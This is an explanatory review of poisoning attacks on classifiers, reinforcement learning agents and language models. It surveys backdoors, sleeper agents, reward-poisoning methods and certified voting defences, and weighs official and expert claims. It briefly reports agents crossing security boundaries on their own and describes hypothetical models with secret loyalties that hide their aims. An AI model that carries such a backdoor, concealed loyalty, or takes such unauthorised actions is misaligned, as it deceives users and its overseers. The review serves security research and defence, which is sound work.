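# Data and model poisoning of language models and reinforcement learning agents: the claimed risk and the state of the evidence

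## What poisoning is and where it can enter training

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the material a model learns from, or with the model itself, so that it later misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

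Researchers use "poisoning" for two different kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data, and the victim then trains on it. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model does), its code, or the updates that other parties send to it. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and complain that using one word for both makes the risk harder to judge. Data poisoning requires only that some text or images end up in a training run, while model poisoning requires access to the training or a victim who accepts a model or code from the attacker. An attacker can also combine the two by training a model on bad data and giving it to the victim. Fendley and colleagues treat this as model poisoning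 because the victim receives a finished model.

Potential attackers differ in their access to training. An outsider has no relationship with the developer and can only leave material where the developer may collect it. A contractor writes or labels data for pay. A supplier provides a dataset, a ready-made model or software, and an insider can reach the developer's own machines. Researchers specify which of these positions they are considering in a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. A result is hard to judge without the threat model, because an attack that works every time is much less alarming if it needs a login to the training server.

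### Classifiers

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. In supervised learning, the developer supplies many inputs, each with its correct label. The training program runs the model on an input, measures how far the output is from the label (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then tests the model on examples not used in training and deploys it if the results are good.

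An attacker can tamper with inputs or labels. The crudest attack is to flip labels, which is easiest for whoever does the labelling, often a contractor. Outsiders tend to control only the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can upload a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns its label. Researchers call an attack without control over labels a clean-label attack. Assuming the attacker lacks this control is more realistic, and such an attacker usually needs more poisoned examples.

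Suppliers and insiders can poison a model in other ways. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker might change the source code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator. They also describe federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server that merges them into one model. Any participant can send a malicious update, and most research on model poisoning has studied this setting.

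### Reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead of labels. It observes the state of its environment, such as a camera image or a set of share prices, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. The agent therefore produces its own training data by acting, often in a simulator.

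*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes how an attacker can exploit this loop. On a small share of time steps, the attacker adds a mark to what the agent observes and changes the reward so that one chosen action looks best whenever the mark is present. Through ordinary training, the agent learns to take that action when it sees the mark. Some earlier attacks also overrode the agent's actions during training, which Rathbun and colleagues consider unnecessary and easier to detect.

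Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the machine on which the agent trains, and so has roughly an insider's access. Someone who can only post online has no obvious way to poison this training, because nobody scrapes an agent's experience from the web. A supplier who built the simulator would have much the same power as the intruder, since a simulator generates the observations and often the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues model only the intruder, so the point about suppliers is an inference from how the training works.

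### Language models

A language model learns in several stages. In pretraining, the model sees a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training reduces the loss in the same way as for a classifier, except that the text itself supplies the right answer. A common rule of thumb is that developers need about 20 tokens for each parameter (roughly, each weight), so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. That is more than any staff could read, and developers gather most of it from the public web. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent and use far less data, chosen more carefully.

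| Stage | What the model learns from | What an attacker could alter | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly web text | Web pages, public datasets | Outsiders, suppliers, insiders |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests paired with good answers | The requests or the answers | Contractors, suppliers, insiders |
| Preference training | People's choices between answers, which teach a second model to give scores | The ratings | Contractors, insiders |
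| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts and the scores they earn | Tasks, scoring code, practice environments | Suppliers, insiders |
| Release and reuse | Nothing new, unless the next user trains it further | Weights and accompanying code | Suppliers, insiders |

The evidence for the last column is fairly concrete for pretraining and less so for fine-tuning. Publishers of some large pretraining datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what later downloaders receive. For fine-tuning, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, suggest that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce the data, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of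 this less. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) states that attacks on the later stages assume access that ordinary web participants do not have.

This is the main reason pretraining gets so much attention. The later stages deserve attention too, because a single contractor's work makes up a much larger share of a small dataset than a single web page does of the internet.

Many organisations skip most of the training stages in the table by starting from a model somebody else trained, and they inherit whatever is in it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, judge it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it relies on. The programme therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models, since buyers often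 have the weights but know little or nothing about how they were trained.

### What attackers want

The least targeted aim of poisoning is general damage, which security researchers call an attack on availability. In the 2008 spam work, the researchers filled spam messages with words common in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail as well. If this goes on long enough, the filter becomes useless. Such damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy tests, and causing it can require poisoning a large share of the training data.

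A targeted attack tries to cause an error on one or a few chosen inputs. For example, the attacker might want a classifier to pass one particular malicious file as safe while handling every other file correctly. The attacker doesn't need to alter the file before it is classified, and the classifier's overall accuracy will hardly change. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

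A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Work on image classifiers in 2017 made the idea familiar. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a false label, and the model then assigned that label to any image with the patch. Unlike a targeted error, a backdoor is reusable, because the attacker can add the patch to any image. But the attacker normally has to influence both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use.

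The line between backdoors and targeted attacks is less clear in language models, because a trigger can be a topic, a writing style or a person's name, which innocent users will supply themselves. Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks in which nobody alters the input. If a model gives hostile answers whenever a user mentions a certain politician, that could be called a backdoor with a very common trigger or a targeted attack on a whole subject. It is more useful to know whether the attacker must act when the model is used, since that determines how much harm can happen without further effort.

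### Tampering with what a finished model reads

After training, a language model may still receive text from search results, documents that a retrieval system fetches from a company's files, or notes that it saved during earlier sessions as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). An attacker can plant text in any of these sources without changing the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues classify hidden instructions in such material as "indirect prompt injection", separately from attacks on training.

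Many people also use "poisoning" for malicious content in a model's retrieval store, memory or conversation. MITRE, a US research nonprofit, publishes a catalogue of attack techniques whose entry *RAG Poisoning* covers malicious documents in a store that a retrieval system searches. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers manipulation of an agent's memory or current conversation. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "embedding" data (text in the form of numbers, which retrieval systems use for searching) in the same definition as pretraining and fine-tuning data, even though OWASP also gives embeddings a separate heading. The 2026 edition keeps both headings, according to SC World's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

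Deleting the attacker's text distinguishes the two kinds of attack. It ends an attack that relies on a document store, but it has no effect once a model has been trained on the text, and the developer then has to retrain the model or find a way to repair its weights. An agent's memory can make the difference harder to see from outside. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) stresses that an agent can carry untrusted input forward, so one bad session may affect many later ones and look much like behaviour planted in training, although clearing the memory stops the effect.

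Run-time tampering can become training-time poisoning if a developer later trains on the affected documents or conversation logs. Until then, evidence about run-time tampering does not carry over to poisoning, because we can infer very little from how often a model obeys a malicious web page in its context about how many such pages a training run would have to contain to poison the model.

### How researchers measure an attack

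The headline figure in most studies is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For N such cases,

ASR = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

where each F is 1 if the attack worked on that case and 0 if it failed. Fendley and colleagues also allow values in between, because whether a summary counts as insulting, for instance, is a matter of degree. Somebody has to decide what counts as success, and the decision moves the number. It also helps to have an unpoisoned model for comparison. If a clean malware detector misses 5% of malicious files anyway, an ASR of 5% means nothing.

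Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs without the trigger. It is measured by accuracy for a classifier and by reward on the intended task for a reinforcement learning agent. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both a high attack success rate (ASR) and normal clean performance. Souly and colleagues also test near-triggers, which are phrases that resemble the trigger but should not set off the poisoned behaviour.

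Persistence is whether a planted behaviour survives later training on clean data. Fendley and colleagues define it as the attack success rate (ASR) measured after a change to the model. It matters a great deal for language models because anything planted during pretraining has to survive all of post-training to reach users.

Researchers express the amount of poison in two ways. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples or documents, and the poisoning rate is their share of all the training data. If an attacker gets 100 poisoned documents into a training set of 1 million, the rate is 0.01%. With the same 100 documents in a training set of 100 million, the count is unchanged but the rate falls to 0.0001%.

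Suppose 100 poisoned documents are enough to attack a model, and the training set then grows a hundredfold. If success depends on the proportion of poisoned documents, the attacker now needs 10,000 of them, so a larger training set offers some protection. If it depends on their number, 100 are still enough and the extra data gives no protection. Earlier studies of pretraining generally fixed a percentage. One used 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion, far more than most attackers could hope to place. Souly and colleagues challenged this approach when they found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried.

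The poisoning rate also depends on what is counted. A rate by documents differs from a rate by tokens whenever the poisoned documents are longer or shorter than average. In reinforcement learning, the rate is the share of observations that the attacker changes, and in some work on model poisoning it is the share of training steps, so a rate of 0.05% in one of these fields has no direct equivalent in another.

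### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Poisoning harms people only if several conditions are met. The attacker must get poisoned data into a training set or get an altered model to someone who will use it. The poison must change what the model learns, and that change must survive later training. The developer must also fail to detect it during checks. If the attack is a backdoor, the trigger must then reach a system that can do damage.

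Controlled experiments, in which researchers deliberately poison a model and compare it with a clean one, mostly test the middle of that chain. They can firmly establish cause and effect for the sizes and settings tested, but the researchers usually give themselves the access an attacker would need. Measurements of how web text flows into training sets can test whether an outsider would have that access. Proofs can cover every attack or every defence of a given kind, which no experiment can, but they apply to real systems only if those systems meet the assumptions.

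The most informative way to study backdoor detection is a blind test, in which one team plants backdoors in some models and leaves others clean, and another team tries to tell them apart. Observing deployed systems is the only way to learn that someone has carried out a real attack and what resulted. However, a shortage of known cases is weak reassurance, because a good backdoor gives no sign until its trigger appears. Expert judgement can consider factors that laboratory experiments don't measure, such as what attackers are likely to want, but it is only about as reliable as the evidence available to the experts.

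## How officials, security experts and literature reviews describe the risk

Officials and security organisations agree that poisoning works in the laboratory but disagree about how hard it would be to poison a real system. Hardly any of them try to estimate how often such attacks happen.

### Taxonomies and catalogues

The NIST taxonomy describes the practicality of poisoning differently in its chapters on predictive and generative AI. For predictive AI, which mostly means classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over training. They then list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal as documented cases. All three systems kept learning from new material after release, so outsiders could influence their training. For generative AI, which includes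 language models, they write that attacks "may be practical" because poisoning a small portion of the dataset can be enough.

The two judgements are compatible. An outsider has little opportunity to poison a classifier that a hospital trains once on its own labelled scans, whereas anyone can publish text that a language model developer may scrape. But a reader who quotes only one of the sentences will misunderstand half the field. The taxonomy also catalogues known attacks more than it assesses risk. Vassilev and colleagues drew on the literature and on conversations with specialists, and they make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable.

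OWASP's entry is a checklist-style guide for people who build applications. Its examples include both attacks and accidents. A competitor might plant falsified documents in training data, a user might type confidential information into a system that later repeats it, or a developer might train on unverified material. To guard against both, OWASP advises developers to track where data came from, vet vendors, keep versions of datasets so that changes show up, and watch the training loss for anomalies. It gives no figures for how common any of these problems are.

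MITRE's ATLAS catalogue groups techniques by the intruder's goal. Its entry *Poison Training Data* describes an adversary who modifies data or labels to embed weaknesses that "may not be easily detectable". The adversary does this either by compromising a supplier or by first breaking into the victim's system. Neither route neatly covers someone who posts text online and waits for a developer to collect it. MITRE also lists poisoned data as a means of "persistence". It uses the word in the usual network-security sense of keeping access to a system after restarts and password changes, not to mean that planted behaviour survives later training.

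PromptRiskDB, an unofficial website that republishes the catalogue, grades the maturity of training data poisoning as "realized" and that of poisoning the model itself as "demonstrated". If "realized" means that somebody has used the technique in a real incident, one case would be enough for that grade, so it does not measure how often such incidents happen.

### Legal duties in the European Union

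The EU's AI Act requires protection against poisoning for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Under Article 15, as reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, security measures must include, "where appropriate", steps to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". The Act calls attacks on pre-trained components model poisoning. Researchers usually use that term more broadly, to include malicious updates in federated learning and changes to a finished model.

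The duty does not yet apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives its starting date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in one annex of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for those in the annex on regulated products.

It is also hard to tell what compliance would look like. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds only that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. Under the Act, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but Article 15 sets no acceptable attack success rate (ASR) and names no test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Providers would also struggle to find a proven backdoor detector for a large language model. Reese and colleagues judge traditional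 detection methods obsolete for such models.

### What practitioners have told researchers

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). More organisations named poisoning than any other attack on machine learning as the one that would hurt them most, and 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Kumar and colleagues thought publicity around Tay might explain some of the concern. Vassilev and colleagues cite these interviews, which were by then five years old, to support their statement that poisoning has "recently" gained more attention in industry.

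For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 139 practitioners. They found that respondents' view of the threat depended partly on how much they already knew about machine learning security. Such surveys are therefore a risky measure of danger, because a security team that learns about poisoning may worry more even if nobody is attacking it. Both groups of researchers also collected their answers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when respondents had mostly classifiers and recommendation systems in mind, so the answers are out of date for language models.

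### Bad supplies, outside attackers and hidden control

People who write about poisoning tend to have one of three problems in mind, and each needs different evidence.

OWASP mostly treats poisoning as a fault in the supply of data and models, and the generative AI chapter of the NIST taxonomy likewise classifies it under supply chain attacks. On this view, developers need to know where their data came from and whether anyone has altered it, and the motive hardly matters. An advantage of this approach is that it requires no evidence about attackers, because careless data handling is reason enough to check. Its weakness is that a capable attacker will make poisoned data look like good data, which makes it hard to catch with quality checks.

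MITRE and the EU legislators instead describe an adversary trying to get past a defence. So do Reese and colleagues, who call the threat "real and strategic" and give the example of an intrusion detector whose poisoned training lets an attacker's traffic through whenever it carries a hidden mark. Evidence for this kind of threat has to include somebody with a motive and a route into training. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists as real-world case studies Tay, attacks on Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION in 2023, and the Pravda network, which it treats as a state-level case. The 2023 item refers to research showing that an attacker could poison such datasets, not to an attacker who was caught doing so.

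The most alarming version concerns power. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes the model work for the attacker. They rank subversion by sophistication:

- A model may have a systematic political bias. They consider this the least worrying kind because ordinary evaluations can find it fairly easily.
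- A model may have a basic backdoor, for example one that makes it write insecure code when a trigger appears. They regard this as technically feasible already.
- A model may have a secret loyalty. It would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations, without waiting for a trigger, and would hide that it was doing so.

The argument for taking secret loyalties seriously is that if a handful of models write most software and draft much of a government's analysis, anyone who secretly controls one of them influences thousands of decisions at once. Planting a loyalty in a model would also take only a few people, whereas a conspiracy of human officials would need many recruits, any of whom could talk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, mentions the same worry about an individual or small group gaining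 covert influence over highly capable models.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that the models of their time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. That premise had weakened by August 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists incidents in which agents crossed security boundaries on their own and published software packages. These incidents don't show loyalty to an attacker, but they suggest that a lack of agency will not prevent such scheming for long.

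Their opening scenario is set in 2028, when a few coding agents write nearly all new code at large American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials, learn how the developer filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The resulting agent introduces subtle bugs only when it recognises American software, and too rarely to stand out. This is a backdoor with a very common trigger, and it doesn't need a secret loyalty. It would require far less of the model than lifelong scheming, so the case for concern does not depend on whether a model could sustain such scheming.

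Bengio and colleagues use the word "tampering" for interference with a system's development that alters its behaviour once deployed, and they write that its feasibility in practice "has not been established". Banerjee and Aarne, in the same year, write that integrity attacks "are already occurring in the wild". These claims conflict less than they seem to. Banerjee and Aarne's example is a single security researcher whose text in public code repositories reportedly made it easier to bypass the safety rules of the model DeepSeek R1. If the account is right, an outsider can affect a released model. But the case gives little reason to think that anyone could give a model a durable hidden goal, which is Bengio and colleagues' main concern.

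### Would ordinary security be enough?

Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect security measures to be enough to prevent tampering, but do not give those researchers' reasons. Presumably, these researchers think developers can restrict access to training data and code, keep logs that nobody can edit undetected, and monitor insiders for unusual behavior. For web datasets, Vassilev and colleagues describe a simple check in which the publisher releases a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, and whoever downloads the file later confirms that it still produces the same code.

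These measures ought to work best against ambitious attacks. A secret loyalty would probably require careful shaping in post-training, which outsiders cannot easily access. Even the officers in the coding scenario first steal credentials so they don't have to guess what the data filter lets through. If the developer stops the theft, their plan becomes much less reliable.

But security of this kind protects the developer's own machines and does not screen the web text that the developer chooses to collect. A hash can show that a page has not changed since the publisher recorded it, but not that the page was harmless at the time. Vassilev and colleagues concede that finding poisoned data within a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Buyers of finished models also cannot secure a supplier's offices, and Reese and colleagues conclude that buyers who find a backdoor cannot be certain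 of having removed it.

As a fallback, developers can treat every model as untrusted and limit what it may do, which doesn't require knowing whether the model is clean. Matsuoka points out that a model running on an isolated network cannot send data out, whatever its weights contain, and that an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them. Such limits would contain many backdoors in agents. They would help much less if the answer itself were harmful, for example if a poisoned model gave an intelligence analyst a slightly skewed assessment.

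So the dispute depends on whether an outsider can produce more than crude effects through public text alone, and whether developers would notice. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing this directly through exercises organised by the US government, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. If well-funded teams failed, that would be real evidence for the optimists. The optimists now rely mostly on experience with other kinds of software, where a reviewer can at least read the code.

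### The experiments behind the statements

Many official and expert statements are based on the same few studies. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update to the International AI Safety Report, includes among its headline points the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a survey of agent security, warns that backdoors may appear only in specific real workflows that tests rarely cover.

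| Who | Statement | Grounds cited |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Poisoning generative models may be practical | One 2024 study of how models of different sizes respond to poison; six other attack studies in the same passages |
| OWASP | Poisoning can create "sleeper agents" and other hidden faults | Eleven links, including two research papers on language models, a talk on web datasets, the Tay incident and several articles |
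| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | As few as 250 documents can plant unwanted behaviour | One study, by Souly and colleagues |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Researchers can train models to pursue simple hidden objectives | One study |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Larger models are more vulnerable, not less | Souly and colleagues, and the same 2024 study that Vassilev and colleagues cite |
| *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* | Tests may miss backdoors in agents | Two 2024 papers, one of them by Rathbun and colleagues |

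The sources overlap more than the table shows. OWASP and Vassilev and colleagues both rely on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic on backdoors that survive safety training, and on the 2023 research into web datasets that INSS counts as a real-world case. Alina Oprea co-authored both the NIST taxonomy and *SleeperNets*, and Hyrum Anderson worked on both the taxonomy and the web-dataset research. Neil Fendley and Ted Staley, who led the 2025 literature review, also belonged to a test team in the US intelligence programme on backdoors. Such overlap is normal in a small specialism, and the people who ran the experiments are often the best placed to explain them, but we shouldn't count a warning repeated by five organisations as five confirmations.

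Later publications also tend to overstate the findings they cite. Banerjee and Aarne write that a small number of samples may poison language models "of any size", but Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also found only that larger size gave no protection. The stronger claim, that larger models are easier to poison, rests on the 2024 study alone, which covered fine-tuning of 24 models. The agent survey uses Rathbun and colleagues' results on reinforcement learning agents to support a warning about agents built on language models, which learn in a quite different way.

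Matsuoka grades each piece of evidence, distinguishing between controlled demonstrations, observations of released systems and confirmed compromises, and does not count a chain of demonstrations as an observed attack. He studied a scenario in which someone plants a dormant instruction in widely used agents and later triggers it to cause large-scale destruction. In material up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case of the full sequence. He considers each part technically credible but does not predict that the scenario will occur.

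### How large is each literature?

Until about 2023, it was fair to say that researchers knew a great deal about poisoned classifiers and little about poisoned language models or reinforcement learning agents. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning from the previous 15 years. Vassilev and colleagues still observe that most backdoor attacks target computer vision, and they give poisoning of predictive AI about nine pages and poisoning of generative AI roughly one.

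Limited access to models explains part of the delay. The US intelligence programme announced its work on backdoors in February 2019, but Reese and colleagues say it could begin on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. Researchers then caught up quickly. In 2025, Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on language models alone. The two reviews used different selection rules, so the ratio between 65 and 100 is not very informative, but the language model literature can no longer be called "sparse".

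Reinforcement learning has changed less. Vassilev and colleagues list computer security, vision, language and tabular data as the fields where researchers have studied poisoning extensively, but not reinforcement learning. A long analysis of backdoor detectors by Reese and colleagues has about 17 pages on image classifiers, 16 on text models, four on reinforcement learning and less than one on large language models. Page counts are a crude measure, and the last figure reflects how late the programme reached large language models, but the counts still show that work on detection lags behind work on attacks.

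"Well studied" somewhat overstates the research on classifiers, too. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have tested nearly all of the main targeted attacks only on images, and that most backdoor defences assume a particular kind of image model and a trigger that never changes. Some of those defences failed when other researchers tried them on malware classifiers with clean-label backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for one kind of AI often fails on another. A developer who works with medical records or network traffic can therefore learn much less from those 100 papers than one might expect from their number.

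Cost also affects which experiments researchers run. A university group can poison and retrain a small image classifier many times, changing one condition at a time. Few groups can afford to pretrain a language model even once, so most of those who study language models poison a later stage of training or start from a model released by others. The literature on language models has therefore grown fastest where experiments are cheap, and much more slowly on pretraining, the stage where outsiders have the easiest access to the training data.

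## What has been proved about poisoning

So far, most proofs about poisoning concern classifiers and small reinforcement learning problems, and few concern language models. Theory should be especially useful for pretraining, because a theorem can cover training runs that are too expensive for anyone to carry out.

### How much poison any classifier can survive

The basic limit dates from 1988. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, imagined a learner that asks for labelled examples one at a time. Most examples are genuine, but with some fixed probability an attacker gets to choose the example. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that the learner can guarantee an error rate below e only if the attacker's share of the examples stays below

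e / (1 + e)

For an error rate of 10%, e is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. No learning method can beat this limit, however much data or computing power it has.

The proof shows that two different rules can produce the same training data once an attacker has added to it. For example, a mail filter might have to learn one of two rules, both of which count scams as spam and personal letters as legitimate. Under rule A, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate. Under rule B, invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate. The training data contains 1,100 messages labelled as spam, 100 of them supplied by the attacker. If rule A is correct, the genuine spam consists of 900 scams and 100 newsletters, and the attacker adds 100 invoices. If rule B is correct, it consists of 900 scams and 100 invoices, and the attacker adds 100 newsletters. The 1,100 messages are the same in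 both cases, and the attacker can do the same to the mail labelled legitimate. Collecting more mail wouldn't help, because it would arrive in the same proportions. No training method can determine from this data which rule is correct, and a filter that learns the wrong one will misclassify 10% of the genuine spam.

Learners can tolerate much less malicious corruption than random mislabeling. When labels are wrong at random, many methods can learn accurately at any noise rate clearly below 50%, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). Kearns and Li found that a learner with enough data can succeed against an attacker who controls a share of the data below e/4, where e is the error rate the learner is allowed, although finding the best rule may take impractically long. The learner needs far more data as the attacker's share nears the most that any learner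 can tolerate. Halving the distance to that limit, Δ, quadruples the first term of the requirement in *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, which is about e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how varied the possible rules are.

The limit is much lower for a learner that sees only one kind of example. Kearns and Li studied rules that join n yes-or-no features with "and". They showed that a learner given only positive examples can reach an error rate of e only if the attacker controls less than e/(n − 1) of the examples. With 101 features and a 10% error rate, that limit is 0.1%.

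These results all concern the average error on ordinary inputs, so they apply to attacks meant to cause general damage. They barely apply to backdoors, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger.

### Guarantees from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a way to guarantee that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change an individual prediction. The developer splits the training set into k parts, assigning each example by a fixed formula that depends only on that example, and trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on every new input. An attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one part, so at most one model changes its vote.

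Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 181 votes for "cat", 40 for "dog" and the rest scattered. Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead by two. The lead is 141, so "cat" still wins after any 70 additions or removals, by 111 to 110 at worst. In general, the number of changes that are guaranteed not to alter the result is half the winning margin, rounded down, after the runner-up gets one extra vote if it would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The guarantee holds regardless of what the poison looks like or what the attacker knows.

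The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tried it on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of training images that can be added or removed while half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
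|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among k models can guarantee protection against at most k/2 changes to the training data. Training more models raises this limit but leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. More models improved the guarantee for the digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 raised the highest possible guarantee from 25 changes to 125, but the models became so inaccurate that the typical guarantee fell.

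The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, as a labelling contractor might. The developer can then train every model on all the images and divide up only the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89% accurate, and its classifications of half the test images could withstand 392 false labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes another improvement, training several models on each example. Voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

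Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general limit on any such defence. If the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, then a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. Roughly speaking, once one example in every n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually include some poison. Wang and colleagues proved the limit for a few simple problems and left the general case as a conjecture. They also showed that, if the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

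Under this rule, a larger training set can tolerate more poisoned examples. If n is 1,000, a million examples could tolerate around 1,000 poisoned ones, and 100 million could tolerate around 100,000. The fixed count of 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues can be consistent with this rule, because Wang and colleagues describe the best possible defence of a classifier, whereas Souly and colleagues trained language models in the ordinary way, on all the data at once. If the conjecture carries over to language models, large training sets offer some protection that ordinary training does not use.

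Voting would take a great deal of data and computation to provide that protection. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires about 500 models that all agree. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens among 500 models, each would get 520 million, which by the usual rule of thumb is enough for about 26 million parameters. The same 260 billion tokens would be enough for a single model with 13 billion parameters. Making each of the 500 models larger wouldn't help, because each would still have too little text to learn from. The developer would also have to run all 500 to generate each word. Agreement is also harder to reach in text, where many next words may be equally good.

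Voting is more realistic in post-training, where the datasets are small and the models can start from the same pretrained weights. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a vote among 20 models based on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, each trained on a separate part of a preference dataset. With 10% of the data poisoned, an attack meant to make the output mention Starbucks succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% of the time against the vote. This experimental result goes well beyond what can be guaranteed, since by Levine and Feizi's rule a vote among 20 models is guaranteed to withstand at most ten changes to the data. The vote would offer no protection against poison in the shared pretrained weights, which would affect every model.

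### Reinforcement learning as an optimisation problem for the attacker

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied an attacker who changes the environment in which an agent learns. The attacker chooses a target policy and looks for the smallest change that makes this policy better than every other by a set margin. A competent agent will then adopt the policy through ordinary training, because in the altered environment it really is the best one. For an attack on rewards, the problem is to

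minimise ‖R′ − R‖, subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(other) + m for every other policy.

R and R′ are the original and altered rewards, ρ is a policy's average reward per step in the altered environment, and m is the margin.

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, which earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. The attacker wants the agent to prefer the second action by a margin of 0.1. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the attacker lowers the first reward by 0.25 and raises the second by the same amount, so the rewards become 0.75 and 0.85.

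If the agent learns as it goes, a different plan requires less tampering in the long run. The attacker leaves the reward for the second action at 0.6 and cuts the reward for the first to 0.5. Once the agent has settled on the second action, the attacker rarely has to interfere, because the reward for that action is genuine. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that, with this kind of attack, the average tampering per step shrinks towards zero.

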